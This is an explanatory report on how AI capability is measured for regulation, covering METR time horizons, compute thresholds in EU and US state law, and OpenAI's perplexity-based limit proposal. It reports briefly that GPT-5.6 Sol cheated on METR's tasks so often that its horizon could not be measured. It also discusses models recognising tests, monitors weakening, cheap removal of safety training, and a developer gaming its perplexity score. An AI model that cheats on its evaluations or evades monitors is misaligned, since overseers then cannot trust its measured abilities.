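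|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both, so its rank depends on the scoring rule.

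Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do, although finding a way round the test is a skill that matters for security. Discarding the attempts avoids both errors, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks where it most needed them.

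The software around a model can affect its result as much as the scoring does. On the same day, ARC Prize published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra, obtained with different software, that were 37 points apart. A statistical interval around either score would not account for that gap. Ranking models fairly requires testing them with the same software, even though a safety test calls for the best software available.

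METR saw a smaller effect when it changed its own testing software. On the same tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Some of this is chance, but METR found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. A software change that helps some models and not others can change how they rank.

### When the tasks are too short

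To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. If a model completes many of the longest tasks, a curve that crosses 50% at 20 hours may fit the results almost as well as one that crosses at 60 hours. None of the tasks in the January set takes more than 30 hours.

Opus 4.6 came close to this limit. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for its time horizon as 5 to 66 hours and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." A few tasks also had a large influence on the estimate. Excluding the tasks that METR had made public lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from almost 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model had done so well on a handful of AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them.

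When METR added an early version of Mythos to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A more capable model could still get a higher number, but that number would depend increasingly on the choice of curve.

METR published its next update on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. Longer tasks make it possible to measure longer horizons, but a figure as round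 as a working week cannot rank Astra against a close rival.

When METR gave models the open-ended task of designing new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at another open-ended task, scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon measured on tasks that a program can mark is therefore a poor guide to how well models do work that requires judgement.

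OpenAI's internal data also show that success rates depend heavily on the type of work. By definition, a model with a horizon of a working week should complete more than half of METR's tasks that take a few hours. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. A horizon measured on METR's tasks could therefore overstate or understate what a model can do in the work a gate is concerned with.

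### What a limit between two models requires

Suppose a regulator wants to allow GPT-5 but stop Opus 4.5, and sets the limit midway between their January horizons on the logarithmic scale, at 262 minutes. If the errors describe how far the true horizons may be from the estimates, each model's true horizon has a 29% chance of being on the wrong side of the limit. If the errors are also independent, the chance that both are on the right side is only about 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, with a limit midway between them at 139 minutes, that chance is about 98%.

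A limit based on danger may not fall in a convenient gap, so it needs a margin. Suppose the limit is ten hours, and the regulator accepts a 5% chance of passing a model that is really above it. For a model with errors like Opus 4.5's, the measured horizon must then be no more than:

600 minutes / e^(1.645 × 0.371) = 326 minutes

Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes, would just pass. If the regulator also allowed for the possibility that the human times made every horizon too low by a factor of 2.3, the cut-off would fall to 142 minutes. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 would then fail, and o3 would pass. Whether a model that fails should face extra safeguards or a complete stop depends on how serious each mistake would be, as with the inconclusive tests of Claude Opus 4.

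Comparing a new model with one that has already passed avoids part of this problem, because errors in the human times affect both. The comparison should always use the same older model, since small increases in risk could add up if each new model were compared only with the latest one to pass.

METR used a comparison of this kind when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350, and judged the model a low-risk step beyond GPT-5. It also considered whether OpenAI had changed the model's design, training incentives or access to tools in ways that mattered for risk. METR could reach its conclusion without knowing exactly how far ahead of GPT-5 the model was.

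The measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol was too imprecise for any reasonable margin to make it usable. With cheating attempts discarded, the interval ran from 13 hours to more than a year of continuous work. METR still concluded that Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, but it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores. OpenAI supplied those scores and had the right to review METR's report before publication.

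## Training-compute thresholds in law and capability reached by other routes

METR can estimate a model's time horizon only after the model exists, and the estimate may not distinguish between two models with similar capabilities. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have instead based thresholds on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California and New York.

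### Why legislators count operations

A company planning a training run knows roughly how many chips it will use, how fast they are and how long they will run. Suppose it has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and keeps them working at 40% of that speed:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

The run passes the European threshold on the fifteenth day and reaches 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations after 100 days, which is still below the American threshold. The company's lawyers can work this out before training starts, and an outsider who knows the size of the data centre can roughly check it.

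Tests for dangerous abilities lack the advantages of a training-compute threshold. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 required specialists and human trials, and still did not settle the main question. A legislature that wrote such a test into law would also have to keep replacing it as models became too capable for it to measure.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute does well on all three criteria, but none of them concerns how well compute predicts danger.

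### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. The lower tier generally begins at 10²³ training operations for models that can generate language, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", and the European Commission's text of *Article 51* presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total.

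A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for the upper tier, or of learning that it will. Under *Article 52* on the European Commission's site, it can then argue that its model's specific characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof, and *Article 52.3* on myctrl.tools requires the Commission to reject arguments that lack sufficient support. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) also describes this right to contest the presumption, which depends on evidence about the model's capabilities.

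The Commission can also place a model with training compute below the limit in the upper tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models already there. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. In Europe, compute determines who has to notify the Commission and who has to prove what, but a model's capabilities can put it in the upper tier or keep it out despite its compute.

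Under the EU AI Act, developers in the upper tier must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. They can show compliance by following the Code of Practice. A developer that prefers another method must show the Commission that the method is adequate, according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

### The two American laws

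California and New York define a "frontier model" in almost the same way, as a foundation model (a broadly trained model adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The training total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes by the developer. If the company in the example followed its 100-day run with 50 days of reinforcement learning on the same machines, its total would reach 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations, above the threshold.

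| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limit | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Can a developer rebut it? | Yes | No | No |
| Can officials add a model below it? | Yes | No | No |
| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million a year for the main duties | The same |
| Reporting serious incidents | Without undue delay | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

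Both states require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers below the revenue limit must still report incidents and publish basic information about each new frontier model. Larger developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, summarise their risk assessments for each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Neither state sets the capability thresholds in that framework or decides whether a model has reached them.

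The frontier AI law that New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required an independent audit every year. The amended version, signed in March 2026, dropped both provisions, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Without the ban, a compute threshold determines which developers need a deployment gate, but each developer decides what its gate requires.

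In December 2026 the three laws are at different stages:

- **European Union.** The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The limit was still 10²⁵ in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026, and the Commission's website describes it as under review.
- **California.** SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. The first review of its definitions is due by 1 January 2027.
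- **New York.** The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports.

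Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also starts in 2027. It includes the independent audits that New York dropped, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. In March the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the states' emphasis on disclosure, arguing that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

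### More capability without more training compute

Training-compute thresholds are based on the assumptions that more training compute produces a more capable model and that a more capable model poses more risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that the Act set its threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations to capture the most advanced models.

Training compute is a sound guide to capability when a developer scales up one method. Each larger version of GPT-2, for example, produced more credible text. Compute is a less reliable guide when methods change. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier, although GPT-5 was clearly more capable. A legal threshold set between the two models' training compute would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

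Epoch's explanation for GPT-5 using less training compute than GPT-4.5 was that OpenAI had relied more on reinforcement learning, which at that time improved a model more per operation than the very large pretraining run used for GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so the comparison is an estimate. Epoch also expected later models to use more compute again, which would make the drop temporary. The case still shows that a change in training method can matter more than a difference in compute.

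Reasoning at run time is another way to get more from a model. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers can solve problems that it would fail if it answered at once. As a rule of thumb, a language model needs about two operations per parameter to produce each token, a word or part of a word. For a model with 100 billion parameters:

| Length of the answer, with reasoning | Operations |
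|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 10¹⁴ |
| 50,000 tokens | 10¹⁶ |

The longer answer takes a hundred times as much computing, but the model's training compute stays the same. Repeated attempts have a similar effect, as Opus 4's best-of-30 score in biology showed. The expense of heavy run-time computing limits how widely a company with millions of users can offer it, but is a much smaller obstacle for an attacker with one important problem to solve.

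A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. The small model acquires some of the large one's ability without repeating its training run. The EU and the American states treat distillation differently. Under the Commission's guidelines, according to Technology's Legal Edge, whether a distilled model counts as general-purpose depends on the compute behind the original as well as the compute for the distillation. That rule is easiest to apply when one company makes both models, because a company that distils a rival's model through its API may not know how much compute the rival used.

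New York's first version applied to any model distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million, the National Law Review reported when the bill was awaiting signature. The amended law removed this provision. It still counts changes that a developer makes to an existing model, but its definition seems to exclude a separate small model trained on a large one's answers.

### More risk without more capability

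The assumption that risk rises with capability also has exceptions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have the same total training compute but pose different risks because of Fable's safeguards.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, others can remove its safeguards very cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. No compute limit could plausibly apply to a change that small. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* says that European rules may treat someone who modifies a model as its developer, particularly if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For a model at the 10²⁵ limit, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, far more than it takes to remove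 refusals.

The California and New York laws also leave out specialised models, because they cover only foundation models with broad training data and general uses. A model trained solely on biological sequences could exceed 10²⁶ operations and still fall outside both laws. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required reports on such models above 10²³ operations, a thousandth of its general threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

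The revenue test has even less to do with danger. It spares small companies the cost of compliance, but a start-up could do as much harm with a powerful model as a large company could. SB 53's opening findings state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

### How efficiency erodes a fixed limit

Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If that amount falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time until a tenth of the original compute is enough is log 10 / log *r* years. For a capability that first took 10²⁶ operations:

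| Annual reduction | Compute needed after one year | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 years |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.8 years |

A capability that at first only a model above the American limit could reach becomes available at the European limit in about two years at the slowest of these rates, and in ten months at the fastest.

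*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed for a given accuracy in predicting text halved about every eight months. This is a reduction by a factor of 2.8 a year, close to the rate of 3. The 95% interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so a tenfold reduction could take from 1.4 to 3.9 years.

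Later estimates of efficiency gains have reached about 6 and 16 times a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues, using the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, also found faster gains than earlier work, though broadly consistent with it. The estimates are uncertain because developers rarely disclose their training compute. They also depend on what counts as efficiency. If a model learned from a larger model's outputs, its low training compute is partly due to the larger model's training, and leaving that out makes progress look faster. The estimates are based on average performance on text or benchmarks, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability might fall at a different rate.

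The Commission can adjust the European compute threshold to account for better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but whether it should raise or lower the threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. The Commission should lower it as algorithms improve if the aim is to cover every model with a certain dangerous capability, but raise it as the largest training runs grow if the aim is to cover the most advanced models of the day. The Act's recitals, in the text published as Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, call for adjustments over time and for a threshold that strongly predicts capability and risk, but they do not specify which way the threshold should move.

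Repeatedly lowering the limit would eventually make it apply to a very large number of developers. If it began at 10²⁵ and were divided by three each year, it would fall to about 1.2 × 10²³ after four years, close to the level at which the EU starts to regulate general-purpose models at all. The limit may not need to fall as far as the compute required for a given capability, because society can adapt to that capability. A model that can find software flaws, for example, is less dangerous a few years later if companies have repaired those flaws. The Commission's 2024 explanation accordingly allows for adaptation as well as technical progress.

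### Open weights and the value of delay

Falling costs matter for staged deployment because a developer can control only its own models. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed ones by about four months in general capability, or nearly 5 points at the recent pace of its index.

Anthropic held back Mythos for four months. If open-weight developers reach a similar level on their usual schedule, a delay that long could use up most of the time in which only the first company has the capability. A delay may hold back rivals that need the model's outputs for distillation, but it does not slow a developer working independently.

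The four-month figure is an average for broad ability, so the lag in hacking or biology could be longer or shorter. Training for particular benchmarks may also make open-weight models look closer to the leaders than they are. Efficiency gains alone don't explain such a short lag, because in four months the compute needed for a capability would fall by a factor of only 1.4 at the slowest rate in the table and 2.5 at the fastest. Open-weight developers must also be using large training runs, distilling other models or copying methods quickly.

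A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. Toh and Jain point out that a safety test of the original model is also of little use for judging the altered versions that others make and share. They would therefore keep the weights of the most capable models private. They support open weights for less capable models, so that people can study them, adapt them to neglected languages and run them without depending on a large company. They note that the US government's telecommunications agency found in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights.

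The EU does not ban open weights for models above its threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations, but it denies those models the exemptions it gives other open-source models, according to CADE. Its requirements can make a developer test a model before publishing the weights, but they cannot undo publication if the tests missed something. A sufficiently efficient model may also stay below the threshold and escape these requirements unless the Commission designates it.

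### Compute as a first filter

These problems do not rule out using compute only as a first filter, as Koessler and colleagues recommend. Such a filter can still be useful if it rarely misses dangerous models, which might then go untested. The compute threshold should therefore be low, even though developers will spend time testing many models that turn out to be harmless. The first round of tests can be a quick comparison with a model that has already passed.

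Toh and Jain likewise propose that compute should set "a floor, not a ceiling". They would sort models into three tiers by compute, benchmark scores, tests for dangerous abilities, autonomy and intended use, and assign each model to the highest tier that any of these indicates. A large training run could then move a model into a stricter tier, but a small one could not lower the tier set by the other indicators. A rule based on compute alone might have put GPT-5 in a looser tier because of its smaller training total.

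The European scheme comes closer to this rule than the American ones because the Commission can add a model whose compute is low. That power is useful only if someone notices the model, so the Commission or its scientific panel would need benchmark results for models below the limit, especially distilled models and specialised biological ones, and developers would have to report post-training as well as pretraining. California and New York could get some of this benefit by regularly updating their definitions, but their laws would not cover a dangerous model that appeared between updates.

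A compute limit also has to stay verifiable. That is fairly easy for one long run in a known data centre, but harder when a developer spreads training over several sites, builds on someone else's weights, or buys training data that another model generated. Each additional route to capability that a legislature tries to count takes away some of the simplicity that made compute attractive.

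## OpenAI's 2026 proposal to set development limits by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed development limits based partly on a trained model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. Compute thresholds instead limit what a developer puts into a training run. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for the idea in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which the company published on 22 November with a chart of its own pretraining results since GPT-3.5. Eight days later chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman backed it in a second OpenAI post, which calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ".

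Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key to coordinating an AI slowdown*, describes Pachocki's post as partly a response to the news that a mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, which many consider the greatest unsolved problem in mathematics. METR's estimate that Anthropic's research was moving twice as fast as before had already alarmed many researchers, although METR thought the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

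### How to calculate perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To score the model, a tester runs it over text that it has not trained on and records the probability it gave to each token that actually appeared. Log-perplexity, also called cross-entropy loss, is the average of the negative logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here *N* is the number of tokens, and *pᵢ* is the probability the model assigned to token *i* given the tokens before it. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of this average.

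Suppose a line of code has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6. The negative natural logarithms are 0.11, 0.69, 1.61 and 0.51. Their average is 0.73, so the perplexity is e^0.73, or about 2.07. More than half of the sum of the logarithms comes from the third token, which has the lowest probability.

Head Topics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026) explains perplexity intuitively. A model that has narrowed the next token down to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

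Pachocki does not specify which logarithm OpenAI uses, but natural logarithms are usual for training loss. On that assumption, his figures convert as follows:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive use of written reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | 0.76 | 2.14 | New results in mathematics |
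| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown |

The differences in loss look small because they are averages over many tokens. The geometric mean probability that the model gave to the right token rose from 37% at GPT-3.5's loss to 47% at a loss of 0.76.

The test text comes from OpenAI's internal codebase rather than from a broad sample of human writing. Hindustan Times describes it as a fixed snapshot that the company kept out of training. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies most on perplexity results from that text. He left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because, given their training data, how well they predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities.

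### From better prediction to a common limit

Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor. Compression and prediction are essentially the same task, because a program that predicts which tokens are likely can give them short codes. The ideal code for a token with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits. At GPT-3.5's loss, 1,000 tokens of OpenAI's source code would compress to about 1,430 bits, compared with about 1,100 bits at a loss of 0.76.

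According to Pachocki, this single process creates most of what a model can do, and developers then use prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to bring out particular abilities. For example, GPT-4 could already reason usefully in writing, and OpenAI built its later reasoning models by developing that ability. He argues that new abilities emerge mainly as loss falls, without anyone designing them.

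Pachocki expects loss to fall faster once AI systems help to find better pretraining methods. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems in mathematics for more than a year when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, which began solving them one after another. He thinks pretraining research could see a similarly rapid run of results as soon as 2027. He acknowledges that skill at proofs may not carry over to a field that depends more on experiments, but points out that deep learning researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. The steep fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 is weak evidence for such a run, because he attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation.

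Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He also expects that models will recognise tests more often and that the main methods of checking their alignment will work less well. He doubts that research on monitoring can keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and to promise not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Further limits would follow, each with its own condition.

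Altman and Brockman state this as two principles. First, developers should limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and relax the limit as safety methods and human abilities improve. Second, developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, starting with one that depends on whether people can still monitor the models.

Perplexity can mark a series of thresholds, but a limit relative to people would require a human score on the same text, which neither post gives. A human score would mean little anyway, because people do not write programs by assigning probabilities to tokens.

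### What the posts leave undecided

Neither post sets the first limit. Pachocki expects new abilities in the range of 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't propose stopping there. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post by Altman and Brockman also leaves out who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. According to a Reuters report relayed in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Pachocki's post doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

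OpenAI's staff told early critics that they were not yet making a specific proposal. That is reasonable for an opening post, but without a milestone, developers would not know what they must achieve before going past the limit. Suppose developers agreed to stop at a loss of 0.70 until a new monitor could detect 99% of a model's attempts at sabotage. They would still need to agree on who writes the test cases and what to do if the model can tell a test case from real work.

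Zach Stein-Perlman, who also questioned the value of staged release, argues in a comment on Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to continue, or is likely to find out soon. If he is right, developers that reached the limit would have to choose between stopping indefinitely and accepting weaker evidence.

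### Why loss stayed flat while models improved

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks perplexity is a good candidate for tracking progress. But in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), he points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Pachocki's text gives no number for GPT-5.2, so this comparison is based on the chart.

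Epoch AI's index rose over those years from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5, which OpenAI released a few months before GPT-5.2. Under the index's formula, that gain raises the predicted score on ARC-AGI from 2% to 72%.

Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. This is plausible because OpenAI measures perplexity on the base model, before most of that work begins. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for trying several approaches to a problem, checking its steps and using tools. The finished model then solves problems that the base model would usually fail, but the base model's loss on a file of code stays the same. Pachocki himself lists this as a weakness and says that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity.

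A limit on loss has the same problem with GPT-4.5 as a limit on compute. Mowshowitz reads the model's loss as similar to that of GPT-5.5, which came after pretraining began to improve again. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5.2, which is more capable.

A loss limit can miss dangerous abilities in the same way. If Mowshowitz is right about the chart, OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved on GPT-4 by July 2025, when the company applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent. A loss limit that allowed GPT-4 might well have allowed ChatGPT agent too.

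The abilities may already have been latent in GPT-4, with post-training only bringing them out. Loss would then measure a model's potential correctly, but developers might take years to find out what a given loss makes possible. A limit that looked safe when they set it could turn out to be too loose without any model crossing it. If post-training instead creates abilities that the base model lacks, no limit on pretraining loss can cap what the finished model does. Pachocki accepts that the line between pretraining and post-training can blur. In either case, developers would need to test finished models, which may be why both posts call for other measurements alongside perplexity, though neither specifies which.

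Part of the flat stretch may also come from the way OpenAI measured loss. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart does not correct for a change of tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokeniser split the code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that still scored 0.91 per token would have improved to the equivalent of about 0.86 on the old scale. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the way loss was measured produced the shape of the whole curve. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it held out only a small amount of data. Even if both concerns are right, post-training still improves a model without lowering the reported loss.

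### Tracking progress without predicting abilities

Pachocki claims that models become more capable as their loss falls, but he does not claim that a given loss reveals which ability comes next. He writes that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, that he does not know what will appear at 0.68 to 0.70, and that OpenAI may not be testing for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, likewise said of the chart that nobody on Earth had predicted where the abilities would fall.

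An average over all tokens is a poor way to detect a particular skill. Suppose a dangerous skill affects only one token in 10,000, such as the crucial step in an attack program. If the model learns the skill and its probability for those tokens rises from 1% to 90%, its loss on them falls by ln 90, or 4.5. Its average loss falls by only 0.00045, which is too small to show in figures that OpenAI rounds to two decimal places.

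The sequence in Pachocki's post, from conversation to reasoning to mathematics, also describes only one company's history in retrospect. Another developer with more data on biology and less on mathematics could reach a loss of 0.76 with a different set of abilities. Even at OpenAI, losses and abilities match only approximately. Pachocki associates transformative abilities in cybersecurity with losses below 0.8, but the company was already treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, had a base model close to 0.82, so GPT-5.3-Codex had probably not reached 0.8 either.

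A limit meant to stop developers before their monitoring fails can work without predicting the next ability. It assumes only that models tend to become more capable and harder to monitor as loss falls. Developers would then be preparing for unknown abilities in general, so it makes sense to base the condition for continuing on monitoring rather than on a test for a specific danger, such as biological weapons. A list of capability thresholds covers only the dangers somebody has thought of, so it cannot prepare developers for unknown ones.

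Pachocki's forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is hard to check because he extrapolates from recent progress, and almost any impressive new result could count as transformative. The forecast is a reason to prepare before models reach that range, but it is weak evidence that stopping at 0.70 is more dangerous than stopping at 0.72.

### Comparing one developer's loss with another's

Anthropic's tokeniser uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, as Davidmanheim points out. Each token is then easier to predict, so a simple comparison of loss per token makes Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than they are. Invented figures for two models and the same 1,000 characters of code show the effect:

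| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 250 | 320 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Total loss | 200 | 224 |
| Loss per character | 0.200 | 0.224 |

Model A predicts the code better, but a limit of 0.75 per token would stop B and allow A. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters fixes this, and three OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment was not hard to make. Davidmanheim still objects to how OpenAI handled the proposal. He argues that a company that wants a common rule shouldn't leave its competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair.

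The choice of test text is a harder problem to solve. A model trained on more code will predict code better, and one trained on more medical papers will predict those better, so the ranking of two models can depend on the text. A mixture of texts would represent more kinds of knowledge, but somebody would have to choose the proportions. OpenAI's models may also have an advantage on OpenAI's own code if the company trains them on other parts of it.

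No model can reach a loss of zero, because text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect reader. A programmer might call a variable "total" or "sum", and nothing earlier in the file settles which. Pachocki says that nobody knows how much of the loss on OpenAI's code is unavoidable in this way, and that smaller gains will mean larger leaps in intelligence as models approach that floor. The size of the next step depends heavily on where the floor is:

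| Assumed floor | Share of the avoidable loss removed in going from 0.91 to 0.76 | Share removed in going from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 25% | 15% |
| 0.60 | 48% | 44% |

If the floor is 0.30, the step from the mathematics model to the middle of Pachocki's range is smaller than the step from GPT-4 to the mathematics model. If the floor is 0.60, the two steps are nearly equal by this measure. Developers therefore could not space limits evenly along the scale and assume that each allowed the same increase in ability.

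A developer could also cheat by deliberately raising its model's perplexity, which Stein-Perlman thinks would be easy to do while hardly harming the abilities that matter. For example, a company could multiply every probability in its model's output by 0.95 and spread the remaining 5% evenly over all possible tokens. The most likely token would stay the same, but the loss would rise by up to 0.05, so a model at 0.74 could score almost 0.79. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberately sabotaging the score on a known dataset would be trivial, but thinks perplexity is still harder to game than most plausible alternatives.

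An auditor would catch the crude version by inspecting the model's code. The boundary between training phases would be harder to police, because a company could stop pretraining just short of the limit, continue training on similar data, and call it post-training. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published figures, because the code and base models are private. A workable scheme would probably need an independent evaluator to test every developer's base models on texts it keeps secret.

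### What a limit on loss would catch

Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many schemes for slowing development. Mowshowitz's blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, also quotes Tenobrus, who works at METR but spoke personally. Tenobrus is unsure perplexity is exactly the right measure but considers it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

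Microsoft's model may be an example. In October 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, told employees that the company had a stronger base model than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had trained it with a quarter of the compute, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. If so, a compute limit of half OpenAI's total would have stopped OpenAI's model but allowed Microsoft's, while a limit on loss would have treated the two almost alike. The compute figure is Microsoft's own, and Mint took it from another outlet's account of a staff meeting.

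More chips, more data and better algorithms all lower the loss, so a limit on loss applies whichever of these a developer uses in pretraining, and it does not loosen as methods improve. It is also easy to apply, because a developer can measure loss repeatedly during a run and stop before the limit, without expert graders or human trials. Pachocki expects loss to stay informative, whereas benchmarks quickly become less useful. Deliberate underperformance is probably less of a worry too, because the score comes from a base model that only predicts text and has not yet been trained to pursue tasks.

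Perplexity works as a measure for language models pretrained in different ways, but not for other kinds of AI. A model that learns mainly from protein sequences would have no meaningful score on OpenAI's code, and neither would the video-trained systems that LeCun favours. A distilled model might reason well and still predict raw code poorly. Altman and Brockman write that shared standards must accommodate different technical approaches, a requirement that perplexity only partly meets.

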